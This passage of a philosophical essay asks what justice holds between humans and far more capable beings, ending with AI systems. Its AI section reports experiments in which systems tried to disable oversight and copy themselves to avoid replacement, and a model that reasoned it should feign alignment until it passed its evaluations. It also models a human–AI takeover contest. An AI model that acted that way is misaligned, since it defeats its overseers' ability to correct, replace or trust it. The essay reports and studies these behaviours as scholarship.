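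Cripps argues that if both the tiger and the gazelle have claims, it may be impossible to satisfy them all. She concludes that the nonhuman world lies outside the circumstances of justice as people usually apply them to human society. This may explain why nobody can make relations among wild animals just, but it doesn't show that a lion in a trap has no claim against the men tormenting it, because they could satisfy that claim by stopping. The difficulty is in satisfying every animal's claims against every other animal, and Nussbaum could give up that aim while keeping most of what she wanted from humans.

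Nussbaum's approach is also awkward for humans living under a superior being, which might treat our wars as she treated the tiger's hunting and give us a harmless substitute. The capabilities approach gives us some defence, because its list for humans includes practical reason and control over our environment, and a being that ran our lives would take these away. The political theorist David Schlosberg proposed a less comforting alternative, in which species and ecosystems have claims of their own and being food for others is part of how some creatures flourish. A being that ate villagers could describe their deaths in the same terms. Nussbaum would reject this description because she holds that each individual's flourishing matters, and being eaten is not part of a villager's flourishing.

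### Whether this is only beneficence

A follower of Hume or Gauthier might object that these theories are no longer about justice. If the strong owe something to those who can neither help nor harm them, perhaps they owe kindness, which philosophers have mislabeled as justice.

But the two differ when the strong party does nothing, or does the wrong thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill steals Alice's computer. He has to give it back even if she is richer than she deserves to be and a wealthier man could replace it more easily. If Alice had lost it in a boating accident, she might have an insurance claim but no complaint against Bill. Likewise, newcomers who took the grain would have to return it or make up for the loss. They couldn't settle the matter by being equally generous to another village, as a benefactor could.

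The objection has more force against claims to be helped. When Nussbaum says that someone has a claim to health, it may be unclear who has to provide it and how great a burden they may have to bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it is not unjust for a child to be born with a cleft lip, since nobody caused it, but it may be unjust to deny her surgery once surgeons can repair it. Whether it is unjust depends largely on who could operate and what else they have to do. If a superior being refused to cure the villagers' illnesses, people could reasonably disagree about whether it had wronged the villagers or had only been unkind. There would be less room to disagree if it took medicine the villagers already had.

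### An agent that does not care to justify itself

All of these theories begin with people who want something besides their own advantage. Rawls's citizens have a sense of justice, and the people in Scanlon's theory want to justify themselves to others. Cross quotes Barry as admitting that his argument presupposes a desire to live in a society whose members all freely accept its rules. Diemut Bubeck, one of Barry's critics, doubted that the argument could work unless people were already in the habit of restraining themselves for moral or religious reasons.

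Barry thought it absurd to demand that a theory of justice pick people up "by the scruff of the neck" and force them to behave. That seems right, since nobody faults a proof that theft is wrong for failing to stop thieves. But Barry also criticised mutual advantage theories for failing to connect what justice requires with a motive for doing it, so his own theory needed to supply one. He proposed the desire for grounds that others could accept, which he called an original impulse of human nature that develops under normal conditions of life. The *London Review of Books* essay found this motive "under-motivated" even for humans, who might not feel it toward strangers on the other side of the world. A superior being may have neither a human nature nor a human upbringing, so Barry's explanation gives us no reason to expect it to have this impulse.

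The same essay discusses the English philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who interrogated the Nazi security chief Ernst Kaltenbrunner at the end of the Second World War. Hampshire came to think that the most basic division in public life is between those who are willing to discuss their position and those who aren't. If the being is willing to discuss its position, the villagers can show it that their objection to losing the grain is stronger than its objection to leaving it. But a being that doesn't care whether it can justify itself to them could agree with every step of their argument and take the grain anyway.

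## Whether more capable beings would have a higher moral status

If someone objected to villagers shearing their sheep and eating them in the autumn, most of the villagers would say that people can reason and sheep can't. A superior being that cared about justifying its use of the villagers could say that it reasons far better than people do. If better reasoning entitles the villagers to use sheep, it seems to entitle the being to use the villagers.

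A more capable being that claimed a higher moral status would be saying that it counts for more in its own right and that its claims outrank ours. In his note on the great Aeon, Kant denied that a higher being has a right to command us, but a being could give up any claim to command and still think its life mattered more than ours.

One reply is that the villagers were wrong about the sheep. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that comparable interests count the same whoever has them, so a rat's toothache matters as much as a child's if it hurts as much. But most people want to say both that humans count for more than sheep and that all humans count equally. Arneson (1999), in *What, if Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls the difficulty of saying both the "Singer Problem". Humans differ in how well they reason, so if reasoning raises people above sheep, it should raise the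 cleverest villager above the others. The being makes the same argument for ranking above the villagers, based on a larger difference in ability.

Appealing to membership in the human species doesn't help much. Arneson imagines green slime from another planet that turns out to be rational and autonomous, and thinks we would have to treat it as we treat people. He also considers a rule that every species must favour its own members, which would require a Martian to save one demented Martian instead of ten ordinary humans, even if the Martian would prefer to save the humans.

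### Points inside a circle

Rawls's range property is the best-known answer to the Singer Problem. He compared it to being inside a circle, where a point near the centre is no more inside than a point near the edge. Similarly, someone whose two moral powers are far above the required minimum is no more a moral person than someone who just reaches it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply Rawls's test to AI systems and conclude that a system with both powers would share our moral status, even if it felt nothing.

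Arneson objects that Rawls gives no reason to ignore differences above the threshold. Suppose that height determined moral status and everyone over six feet was a first-class citizen. These citizens would all share equally in the property of being over six feet. But if being taller is better, it is hard to see why someone seven feet tall shouldn't rank above someone six feet one. Rawls's circle example shows that people can share a property equally while differing in what underlies it, but it doesn't show that their rights should depend on the shared property.

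A superior being would raise what Floris (2023), in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, calls the "variations objection", which asks why a saint and a barely moral villain should count the same. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes a different objection, about where the line falls. It seems arbitrary to give one being a status and deny it to another that has only slightly less of the same capacity. A thick line would help with this second objection, because beings in a grey area could have an uncertain status, but it wouldn't answer the first.

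A Kantian might look for a capacity that has no degrees, such as the ability to choose an end at all. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that chooses an end only three times in its life, once a decade, and each time chooses lunch. It has the capacity, but we would hardly call it a person. He thinks we value the ability to choose sensibly and at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated considerations, and some people are better at this than others.

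### Reasons to ignore the differences

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2011) gives a reason for stopping at the threshold. He argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. Once someone clearly meets the minimum, we shouldn't measure her inner capacities to decide what rights she has. An election official may check a voter's age, but testing how well the voter understands the budget and weighting her vote accordingly would be insulting.

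In *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), Carter adds that we can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying that people differ in the underlying capacities. He also holds that moral or political status is a social construct, and that people ought to base it on the range property.

Carter gives the right sort of reason, because it concerns how people should treat one another and doesn't depend on their being equally able. It works best where someone would have to pry to discover the differences in ability. But a superior being's abilities might be obvious to us from a distance, and ours might be obvious to it. Carter could reply that we often notice a neighbour's brilliance without thinking it gives her more rights. That is true, but then something other than the insult of being measured must explain why it doesn't. A status that people construct also gives them little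 protection against a being that would prefer to construct a different one.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends range properties in another way in *One Another's Equals* (2017). He thinks it can be reasonable to care whether something falls within a range without caring where. Hoboken is on the edge of New Jersey, just across the river from New York, and Princeton is well inside the state. The difference matters to a commuter, but New Jersey's law applies equally in both places.

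Waldron's point fits at least part of justice. Suppose what matters is whether someone can make claims and answer the claims of others. A professor of finance who borrows ten pounds from a bricklayer owes him ten pounds, just as another bricklayer would. Her better understanding of debt doesn't reduce what she owes or increase what others owe her. Similarly, a superior being that promised to leave the barns alone would be as bound as a villager who made the same promise.

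It is less clear that this helps when there is one dose of medicine and both the being and a villager will die without it. Both can make a claim to the medicine, but the question is how much each life matters, and promises and debts don't seem to settle that.

### Buchanan and McMahan on enhanced humans

Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with human enhancement, the use of genetic or other technology to increase people's abilities. They ask, for example, whether descendants far more intelligent than we are would have a higher moral status than ours.

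Buchanan, who distinguished reciprocity from subject-centred justice, doubted in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that more capable beings would have a higher moral status. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (Agar, 2012) sets out Buchanan's reasoning. A person is someone who can reason about what to do, answer for her conduct and ask others to answer for theirs, and anyone who can do this has the status of a person, however well she does it. Improving these abilities would therefore produce "an enhanced person", not a new kind of being with a higher status. People already differ greatly in these abilities, and we don't conclude that they differ in status.

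Buchanan also asked what would qualify a being for a higher moral status, and found the idea unconvincing without an answer. He didn't claim to have shown that such a status was impossible, and warned against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence".

Another difficulty is that persons already seem to have the strongest possible protection. If it is always wrong to sacrifice a person for others, no being could have a stronger claim against being sacrificed. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, replies that hardly anyone really believes it is always wrong. Most people would allow killing one innocent person if this were the only way to prevent the murder of enough others. If a person's protection has limits, another being's protection could be stronger.

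McMahan supposes that killing one ordinary person could be justified only if it saved about a thousand others. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental powers exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who live longer and better lives. He finds it plausible that one could kill an ordinary person to save perhaps 900 supra-persons, but that killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000. Supra-persons would then have more protection than people, who would still have much more than animals.

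In this example, supra-persons also lose more when they die, since they have longer and better lives ahead of them. This could explain why saving fewer of them would be enough to justify the act, without any difference in status. A fairer test would use supra-persons whose lives were no longer or happier than ours. It is then much less obvious that saving 900 of them would justify what saving 900 of us would not.

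McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvements to the abilities we already have. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged from improvements to abilities found in animals, so further improvements might produce something new again. He suggests that supra-persons might have a strong form of free will, which many people wrongly believe humans have and animals lack. Or they might experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view.

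These abilities seem to bear more on what supra-persons would owe others than on what others would owe them. A being with a stronger form of free will would be more responsible for what it did. A being that could feel a villager's hunger would know better than anyone why it should not take his grain. We expect more of a doctor than of a passer-by when someone collapses in the street, but we don't think the doctor's life matters more.

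McMahan admits that his speculations prove nothing, but he finds it "too congenial to be true" that there is a single threshold, with all animals below it and humans and all superior beings above it. A convenient belief can still be true, but its convenience is a good reason for people to examine the threshold carefully.

Other writers agree that Buchanan hasn't solved the problem. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan's response fails, but he proposes another answer to people who oppose enhancement for this reason. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* makes the stronger claim that anyone who bases moral status on respect for persons is committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons.

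### Agar's argument from three statuses

Agar thinks that beings with a higher status than persons, whom he calls post-persons, are probably possible. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement affects status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but larger ones might. A Spanish school uses weak thresholds when it puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability, but one who improves enough will move up. Similarly, all existing humans could have the same moral status without that status being the highest.

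Agar then explains why we can't describe a higher moral status. If it depended on some form of reasoning, then anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least badly, and would already have the status. He compares this with fully understanding Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which requires being able to produce the main steps of the proof. So we should expect to be unable to describe a higher status if there is one, although Agar accepts that we should also expect this if there isn't.

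This seems to require more understanding than is necessary. Someone born blind can learn that sighted people know what is across the river without touching it, and he can work out why this is useful. The villagers might likewise know roughly what a superior being's ability did and why it mattered without being able to use it. McMahan's two examples describe abilities in this way.

Agar's positive argument is inductive. We know of three moral statuses: the zero status of rocks, the status of sheep and other sentient animals, and the higher status of persons. He sees no upper limit to practical reasoning, so there is a vast range of possible improvement beyond us. Since three statuses occur in the small range we know, he thinks there is probably at least one more in the range beyond it. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which starts from one known case,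 while his argument starts from three.

But we can infer little from the number of steps in moral status so far unless we know what produced them. A child may not drive, a learner may drive with an instructor, and a qualified driver may drive alone. A racing driver is far better than the test requires, but it doesn't follow that he may ignore red lights. Sheep have a higher status than rocks because things can go well or badly for a sheep, and persons have a higher status than sheep because they can make claims and answer them. Neither explanation suggests that beings much better at making claims would have a higher status than persons.

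Agar argues that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no obligation to create them. He assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved, but argues that this might include using us in medical experiments, as we use monkeys. Ordinary people would have no complaint against the post-persons for such treatment, only against whoever had decided to create them. Agar's argument is about whether to create such beings, so it doesn't help villagers who already live across the river from one.

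### Higher status and larger interests

A being could gain much more than we do from a fair division without having a higher moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, draws this distinction for minds that might run on computers. It uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that gains far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and "super-patient" for one whose moral status is higher. A super-beneficiary might feel more intense pleasures than any human, or think so fast that it has many years' worth of experience in one calendar year.

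Suppose 101 sacks of grain wash up on the riverbank, and neither the village nor the superior being has anything else. The village's benefit from any number of sacks is the square root of that number, so four sacks do it twice as much good as one. The being gains ten times as much as the village would from the same number of sacks. The table shows how four rules would divide the grain.

| Rule | Village's sacks | Being's sacks | Village's benefit | Being's benefit |
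|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of grain | 50.5 | 50.5 | 7.1 | 71.1 |
| Largest total benefit | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Largest total, with the being's benefit counted double | 0.25 | 100.75 | 0.5 | 100.4 |
| Priority to the worse off | 17.9 | 83.1 | 4.2 | 91.2 |

The second rule gives equal consideration to equal interests, because a unit of benefit counts the same whoever gets it. But it leaves the village with one sack, since any more grain would benefit the being more than it would benefit the village.

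The village would also get one sack if the being gained no more from grain than the village did, but the being's benefits counted ten times as much because of its higher status. We can't tell from the division which explanation is correct. The two explanations lead to different results if the being and a villager have equally bad toothaches and there is only enough medicine for one of them. The being should get the medicine if it has higher status, but equal consideration gives no reason to favor either. The villagers could also use evidence to challenge a claim about larger interests, for example by showing that the being had left most of its grain to rot.

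Arneson notes that the same problem arises among humans. If richer interests count for more, a creative genius may deserve better treatment than an average person. How much better depends on what makes a life good. If only pleasure matters, the genius may have no advantage, but if the highest intellectual achievements matter most, other people's interests may count for very little.

The fourth rule applies what Arneson, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, calls the Priority View: a benefit matters more when its recipient is worse off. The table uses a simple version that adds the square roots of the benefits, which gives the village nearly 18 sacks. But Arneson finds the Priority View implausible for choices between a person and a nonperson, and few people would give up their dinner because a sheep's life is less rich than theirs. A being that ranked the villagers as we rank sheep could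 refuse them this priority too.

All these calculations treat the grain as unclaimed. If the villagers grew it themselves, they have a claim to it, so a being's larger interests threaten them less.

A small share may also be enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving humans 0.01 per cent of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. Total well-being would be almost as high as possible, and humans might still do very well if digital minds had made the world vastly richer. If the being in the example could increase the grain to 101,000 sacks, the village's share of one sack in every 101 would be 1,000 sacks, nearly ten times the original total. But the rule does not guarantee that there will be so much to divide.

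### What a second threshold would require

To have a higher moral status than people, as people have a higher status than sheep, a being would need a new ability, not just more of what people already have. That ability would also have to affect what others owed the being. Breathing underwater, for example, would be a new ability for humans, but it wouldn't give anyone a better claim to the last dose of medicine.

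Even if an ability created new claims, it might create them only among those who had it. If supra-persons could experience each other's thoughts, they might owe each other a kind of discretion that nobody could owe a villager. That would not weaken the villagers' claim to their grain. So a second threshold would let superior beings use us only if it also weakened the claims we already had.

Agar argues that more capable beings, or "post-persons", would have a higher moral status than people. He considers two reasons why it is wrong to sacrifice people in medical experiments for the benefit of others. One is that people have practical reason, which they would keep if post-persons arrived. The other is that people have the highest status of anyone involved, which would then no longer be true. He prefers the second reason because we already let beings of higher status benefit at the expense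 of those of lower status, for example when we feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments on monkeys.

These practices don't favour the second answer over the first. A carrot would have no interests even if there were no rabbits. If it is permissible to experiment on monkeys, the reason may be that monkeys lack something, rather than that somebody else ranks above them. The second answer also makes the villagers' rights depend on facts that have nothing to do with them. The being would have no right to dissect a woman of equal status, but she would lose that protection if it turned out to rank higher, even though she hadn't changed.

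The villagers might still wonder whether they could recognise a higher status if one existed. Agar thinks people should defer to sincere beings that are much more intelligent than they are. He still finds it absurd that 0.999..., with the nines continuing forever, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. However, a mathematician gains nothing by persuading him and can also show him part of the reason, which is that one third is 0.333..., and three times that is both 0.999... and 1.

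A superior being that claimed the right to use the villagers would gain a great deal if they believed it. They could ask whether it would accept the same treatment from a being as far above it as it was above them. If it said yes, that would be some evidence of sincerity. But Hume's Europeans may have sincerely believed they were superior, and they were wrong. The villagers might be mistaken to refuse, since the true explanation could be beyond them, but their mistake would be as understandable as that of a patient who turns down an operation that the surgeon can't explain and would personally benefit from.

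## Humans and far more capable artificial agents

The superior beings discussed so far have been gods, angels and Martians. An artificial intelligence (AI) system might become a real superior being, but people can still withhold systems that outdo them at difficult tasks. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. In tests it found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit them, nearly always after a single instruction from a human. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release it to the public because of the risk.

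Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, classify AI systems by power instead of skill. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in a fight, and a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. They count today's systems as low-power because the owner of a model like GPT-4, which is now old, can turn it off instantly. They also report experiments in which AI systems tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other computers after being told that systems with other goals would replace them. Turning off one machine may not be enough if there are copies elsewhere, but a system that can escape onto another computer is still far from being able to dominate the people who own the computers.

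If justice depends on comparable power, as Hume thought, it could hold between humans and AI systems only while the systems are about as powerful as humans. Humans would owe no justice to earlier, weaker systems, and later, stronger systems would owe none to humans.

### Persons who may feel nothing

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar approach the question of what we owe AI systems through Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*, whereas most people start by asking whether the systems are sentient, meaning whether anything feels good or bad to them. Rawls assumed that reasonable people will always disagree about religion and metaphysics, so a free society needs principles they can accept without settling those disagreements. His account of who counts as a citizen therefore can't rest on a disputed theory of the mind. He based it on the two moral powers: a sense of justice and the capacity to form,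 revise and pursue a conception of the good.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system could have both powers without feeling anything, and that we can attribute the powers based on behaviour alone. If sentience were required, AI systems would have to prove something that humans can't prove about themselves, because there is no agreed account of sentience or test for it. Like Carter, they think it would be insulting to examine someone's inner life before granting her rights. People have often excluded others by claiming that they lacked some inner capacity they appeared to have.

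Behaviour may be poor evidence of a sense of justice, however, in a system that gains by appearing to have one. Salib and Goldstein describe a test in which Anthropic deliberately produced a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. We judge other people by their behaviour too, and some of them may be honest only because they are afraid of being caught, but few will ever be strong enough to take over their community, as a far more capable artificial agent might be.

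Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think present systems have the two powers. They accept that language models are good at analysing moral questions, but find them "deeply inconstant" in acting well. A conception of the good must also last, since a person pursues one over a whole life. A system that ran for only a few minutes might have feelings, but it is unclear whether it could be a person. If a system ever acquires the powers, they expect it to be because developers deliberately gave it lasting commitments and a stable character.

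### What copying and speed would change

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons:

- **Revise** Rawls's conception of the person by adding a sentience requirement.
- **Reject** that conception and adopt one that takes sides on metaphysics.
- **Extend** to artificial persons much the same rights and duties that human citizens have.
- **Rethink** what persons of such different kinds would owe each other.

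Their arguments against testing for sentience also count against revising. Rejecting the conception would impose a disputed doctrine on people who could reasonably refuse it, and they think disagreement about AI minds is just the kind that Rawls's theory can handle. Lazar had briefly defended revising in earlier work. They tentatively prefer rethinking to extending, because our principles of justice were made for beings who are mortal, have bodies and need one another.

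An artificial person might copy itself, merge the copies, restore itself from a backup and survive indefinitely. Suppose it makes a thousand copies the night before an election and merges them the day after. If each copy has a vote, it could win an election by making enough copies. But a single shared vote seems unfair to copies that have spent years apart and now disagree.

These abilities also affect whether Rawls's circumstances of justice hold. An artificial person might work much faster than any human and have no body that anyone could threaten. It would need electricity and computing power instead of food and shelter, so it might not depend on the same scarce goods we do. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it could cooperate on fair terms but might have no need to, like Aristotle's gods, who don't need the city.

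The veil of ignorance also becomes harder to use. People behind it have to consider what someone in each position could accept, and humans may be unable to do this for a system with no inner life. The system might be able to do it for us much more easily, because it would have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

They argue that none of this takes away an artificial person's claims, though it affects what those claims are. They borrow the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that principles which depend on facts rest on deeper principles which don't. For example, "one person, one vote" depends on the fact that people can't multiply overnight. The principle behind it, that nobody should have more say than anyone else, might still hold in a society where some people can.

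Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share a constitution or deal with each other as separate peoples. Their view is fairly reassuring about artificial persons, who would by definition have a sense of justice. It helps less with a system that lacks one but is clever enough to take people's resources.

### A peace that pays for both sides

Salib and Goldstein say that an AI has a goal if its actions tend to bring about a particular result, whether or not it is conscious. They expect future systems to have goals that conflict with ours, because developers can train a system only by rewarding what it does and can't be sure what it has learned to pursue.

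The law now treats AI systems as property. A company whose system shares 40 per cent of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the first system. Either would stop the system from achieving its own goal, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would probably help the company, which gives the system a reason to disable everyone who might intervene.

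Salib and Goldstein model humans and AIs as players in a game. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the payoffs.

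Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to destroy them. A right not to be shut down might help a little. In one version of the game, humans respect this right to some extent but still make the AIs work for them, which gives the AIs a payoff of 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs then do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting the AIs than by leaving them alone. But if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best by attacking.

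This peace also depends on the exact numbers. The AIs must get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, there isn't enough. Since whatever the right gives the AIs comes from humans, the AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep respecting it. Humans might prefer to strike before the AIs grow stronger.

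Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who injures them, so that both sides can gain. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since the side that broke it would leave no court to sue in. But a court could enforce a small bargain in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would let the AI keep its payment, and the right to sue would make it harder for people to get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

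In one model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack, so both sides have a selfish reason to keep trading.

In the calculation, distant gains are worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges, but it could mean that no number of exchanges was enough. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor from one exchange to the next must exceed 0.9994. That may be realistic if the parties trade thousands of times a day, but not if they make one large bargain a year.

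Mutual attack is a stable outcome too, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. In that game, an AI that humans trust will cooperate if peace is worth more to it than confrontation. Contract rights could make peace worth more, but each side would also have to believe that the other knew this. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides the same expectations.

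There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace. But all of these people depended on human labour, whereas a very powerful AI might not need it.

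### When the gap keeps growing

The game gives both sides the same payoffs, so it suits parties of roughly equal power. Suppose the AIs improve until they gain only 0.3 from each exchange with humans. They would then need 16,667 exchanges to match the 5,000 they would gain from an attack, even without discounting future gains. The model also ends after an attack, but a victor could keep using what it captured. An AI that could copy itself might fill the captured computers with workers, and would then need human trading partners even less.

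Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer, because the AIs would then do best to seize human resources at once. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also warns that humans will no longer be able to enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses them.

One reply is that humans own things AIs want and a war might destroy. This would protect humans only until they had sold those things. Salib and Goldstein also think people may stay better than machines at some tasks for a long time, perhaps including delicate manual work. Even after machines became better at every task, comparative advantage could make human work worth buying, though it doesn't guarantee that AIs would gain more by buying than by stealing.

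They mention in a footnote that humans might set up a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. This resembles the villager's threat to burn the barns. It could deter an AI that wanted the resources and couldn't disable the system, but an accident might set it off when no AI had tried to take over.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need. It argues that even superintelligent agents would have reasons to stay loyal to this arrangement, partly because it would protect them from one another.

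Strong agents could protect one another without protecting humans. They could agree never to seize each other's weights and still rob humans. The best reply may be that newer models keep overtaking older ones. An agent that expects to be among the weaker ones next year has a reason to want rules that protect the weak, and might worry about the precedent if other agents robbed humans. Like the Melians' argument to Athens, this reply applies only to agents whose superiority may end.

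Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore seems most useful for the middle stage, as they intended. They say their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything. Humans would grant the rights for their own safety, and each side would honour them because it benefited from doing so.

### Law that artificial agents use and make

Contract rights also need courts that artificial agents can't ignore. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects such agents to have three roles in the legal system, one of which is de facto subject of law. In his example, a founder starts a company with a team of AI agents instead of employees, and one agent collects information from websites, perhaps in breach of their terms. Kolt calls the agent a de facto subject because what it does will either comply with the law or break it, even if the law doesn't recognise it as a person.

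The same agent might buy data under a contract and try to sue if the supplier failed to deliver, which would make it a consumer of law. This gives humans some hope, because an agent that relies on courts to get what it has paid for has a reason to keep them working. An agent that cites a rule against a supplier also has a harder time explaining why the rule shouldn't apply to itself.

In the third role, agents produce and enforce law. They can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. Kolt thinks superhuman abilities to gather information and enforce rules could both strengthen and undermine the rule of law. An agent that noticed every breach of contract could make even powerful companies honor their agreements. But whoever controlled it could control everyone else. If nobody controlled it, the villagers would again have a ruler that no court could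 restrain.

Kolt discusses "legal alignment", the project of designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. One problem is that people didn't write existing law for such agents. A prison sentence, for instance, may mean little to a system with a backup. Another problem is that agents may help write the rules meant to restrain them. Kolt expects humans and AI agents to reshape the law together, and hopes that humans will keep their autonomy. That presumably depends on whether humans can still refuse changes that the agents want.

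### Building in a concern for agreement

Barry relied on a human desire to act on grounds that others could accept. Unlike angels, AI systems are designed by people, who could try to give them something like this desire.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should look for decisions that the people affected would agree to. They define a contract as an agreement that self-interested parties join freely, without deception, manipulation or coercion, because it leaves each party better off than its best alternative would. Bringing everyone together to negotiate usually takes too many resources, so a system could instead simulate the negotiation, predict what would happen if everyone followed a given rule, or apply a rule that came out of earlier agreements. It should use the more demanding methods only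 when they improve the decision enough to justify the extra resources.

Levine and colleagues suggest comparing agreements by multiplying what each party gains compared with not cooperating. Suppose two farmers are dividing ten hours' use of a harvester that neither could use without an agreement. A division of five hours each scores 5 × 5, or 25, while a division of nine hours and one scores 9. An agreement that leaves any party no better off scores 0.

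Suppose instead that one farmer could get six hours without any agreement. The highest-scoring division then gives her eight hours and the other farmer two, because (8 − 6) × 2 is 4 and every other division in whole hours scores less. A very capable agent that used this method in its own dealings with humans would likewise benefit from having good alternatives to an agreement. Forbidding coercion would stop it from counting what it could get by threats, but someone would still have to decide what each party would have without an agreement, as in Gauthier's theory. Levine and colleagues allow for other standards, including Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, under which strength would matter less.

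The method works better when the agent is settling a dispute between humans and has nothing to gain. Even then, the agent only simulates the agreement, so the villagers can't refuse to sign it. Levine and colleagues would keep real negotiation for new situations that affect many people and need a definite agreement, but the agent might be the one that decides when to consult the villagers.

Training might also fail to produce the intended concern. Salib and Goldstein describe a program that learned to collect apples, and shields for protection, in a game full of monsters. When researchers moved it to a game without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though they were now useless. Similarly, a system rewarded for respecting people's objections might learn to respect them, or only to avoid annoying people who can switch it off. Its behavior would look the same in both cases as long as people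 could switch it off.

A developer might want to build an agent that is scrupulously just to humans but has no claims on them. If the developer succeeded in making the agent just, humans might acquire new duties to it. Kant thought no being could have duties but no rights, so on his view the developer would have made a person and then treated it as a tool. On Rawls's view, an agent with duties but no claims might be possible, as long as it had a sense of justice but no conception of its own good.

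### What each answer implies

The table applies the main answers to agents far more capable than humans. It covers only duties of justice, except where it mentions kindness.

| What justice depends on | What the agents would owe humans | What humans would owe the agents |
|---|---|---|
| A shared nature | Nothing | Nothing |
| A shared practice | Fair dealing under the practice, once both take part | The same |
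| Comparable power | Nothing once humans can't resist, though perhaps kindness | Nothing, so humans could break promises to them |
| Mutual advantage | To keep bargains while trade pays better than seizure | To keep bargains on the same condition |
| Shared reason | Not to own, rob or rule humans on one-sided terms | Honest dealing and respect for their freedom, but not obedience |
| Rawls's two moral powers | Fair terms of cooperation, which may need new principles | The same, if the agents have both powers |
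| Justifiability to each person | To act on principles that no human could reasonably reject | The same, if things can go well or badly for the agents |
| The features of the one affected | Respect for each human's good, including control over their own lives | Respect for the agents' good, if they have one |
| Moral status that rises with ability | Perhaps less than they owe one another | Perhaps to give way when their claims outrank ours |

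Accounts of justice based on power and advantage give humans the least protection when they need it most. Humans still have claims under accounts based on reason or justifiability, but the agents may not care about those claims.

What humans would owe the agents often depends on whether anything can be good for a system that feels nothing. Scanlon's theory may exclude such a system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that a person's welfare matters because she has chosen it, so a system that pursued its own conception of the good would have grounds for complaint if we stopped it. This is plausible for a project the system had kept up for years, but it is less clear that frustrating the project would be as bad for the system as hunger is for a villager.

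Artificial agents also differ from Martians in a way that matters to the second row. Thompson worried that humans and Martians could share an idea of justice only by accident. A system that learned about promises and debts from human writing would share our idea of justice because it got that idea from us. It might know what the villagers mean by a pile of stones better than most of their grandchildren do. It would then have the understanding needed to take part in the practice, but it might still not take part.

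### Whether design and institutions could make up the difference

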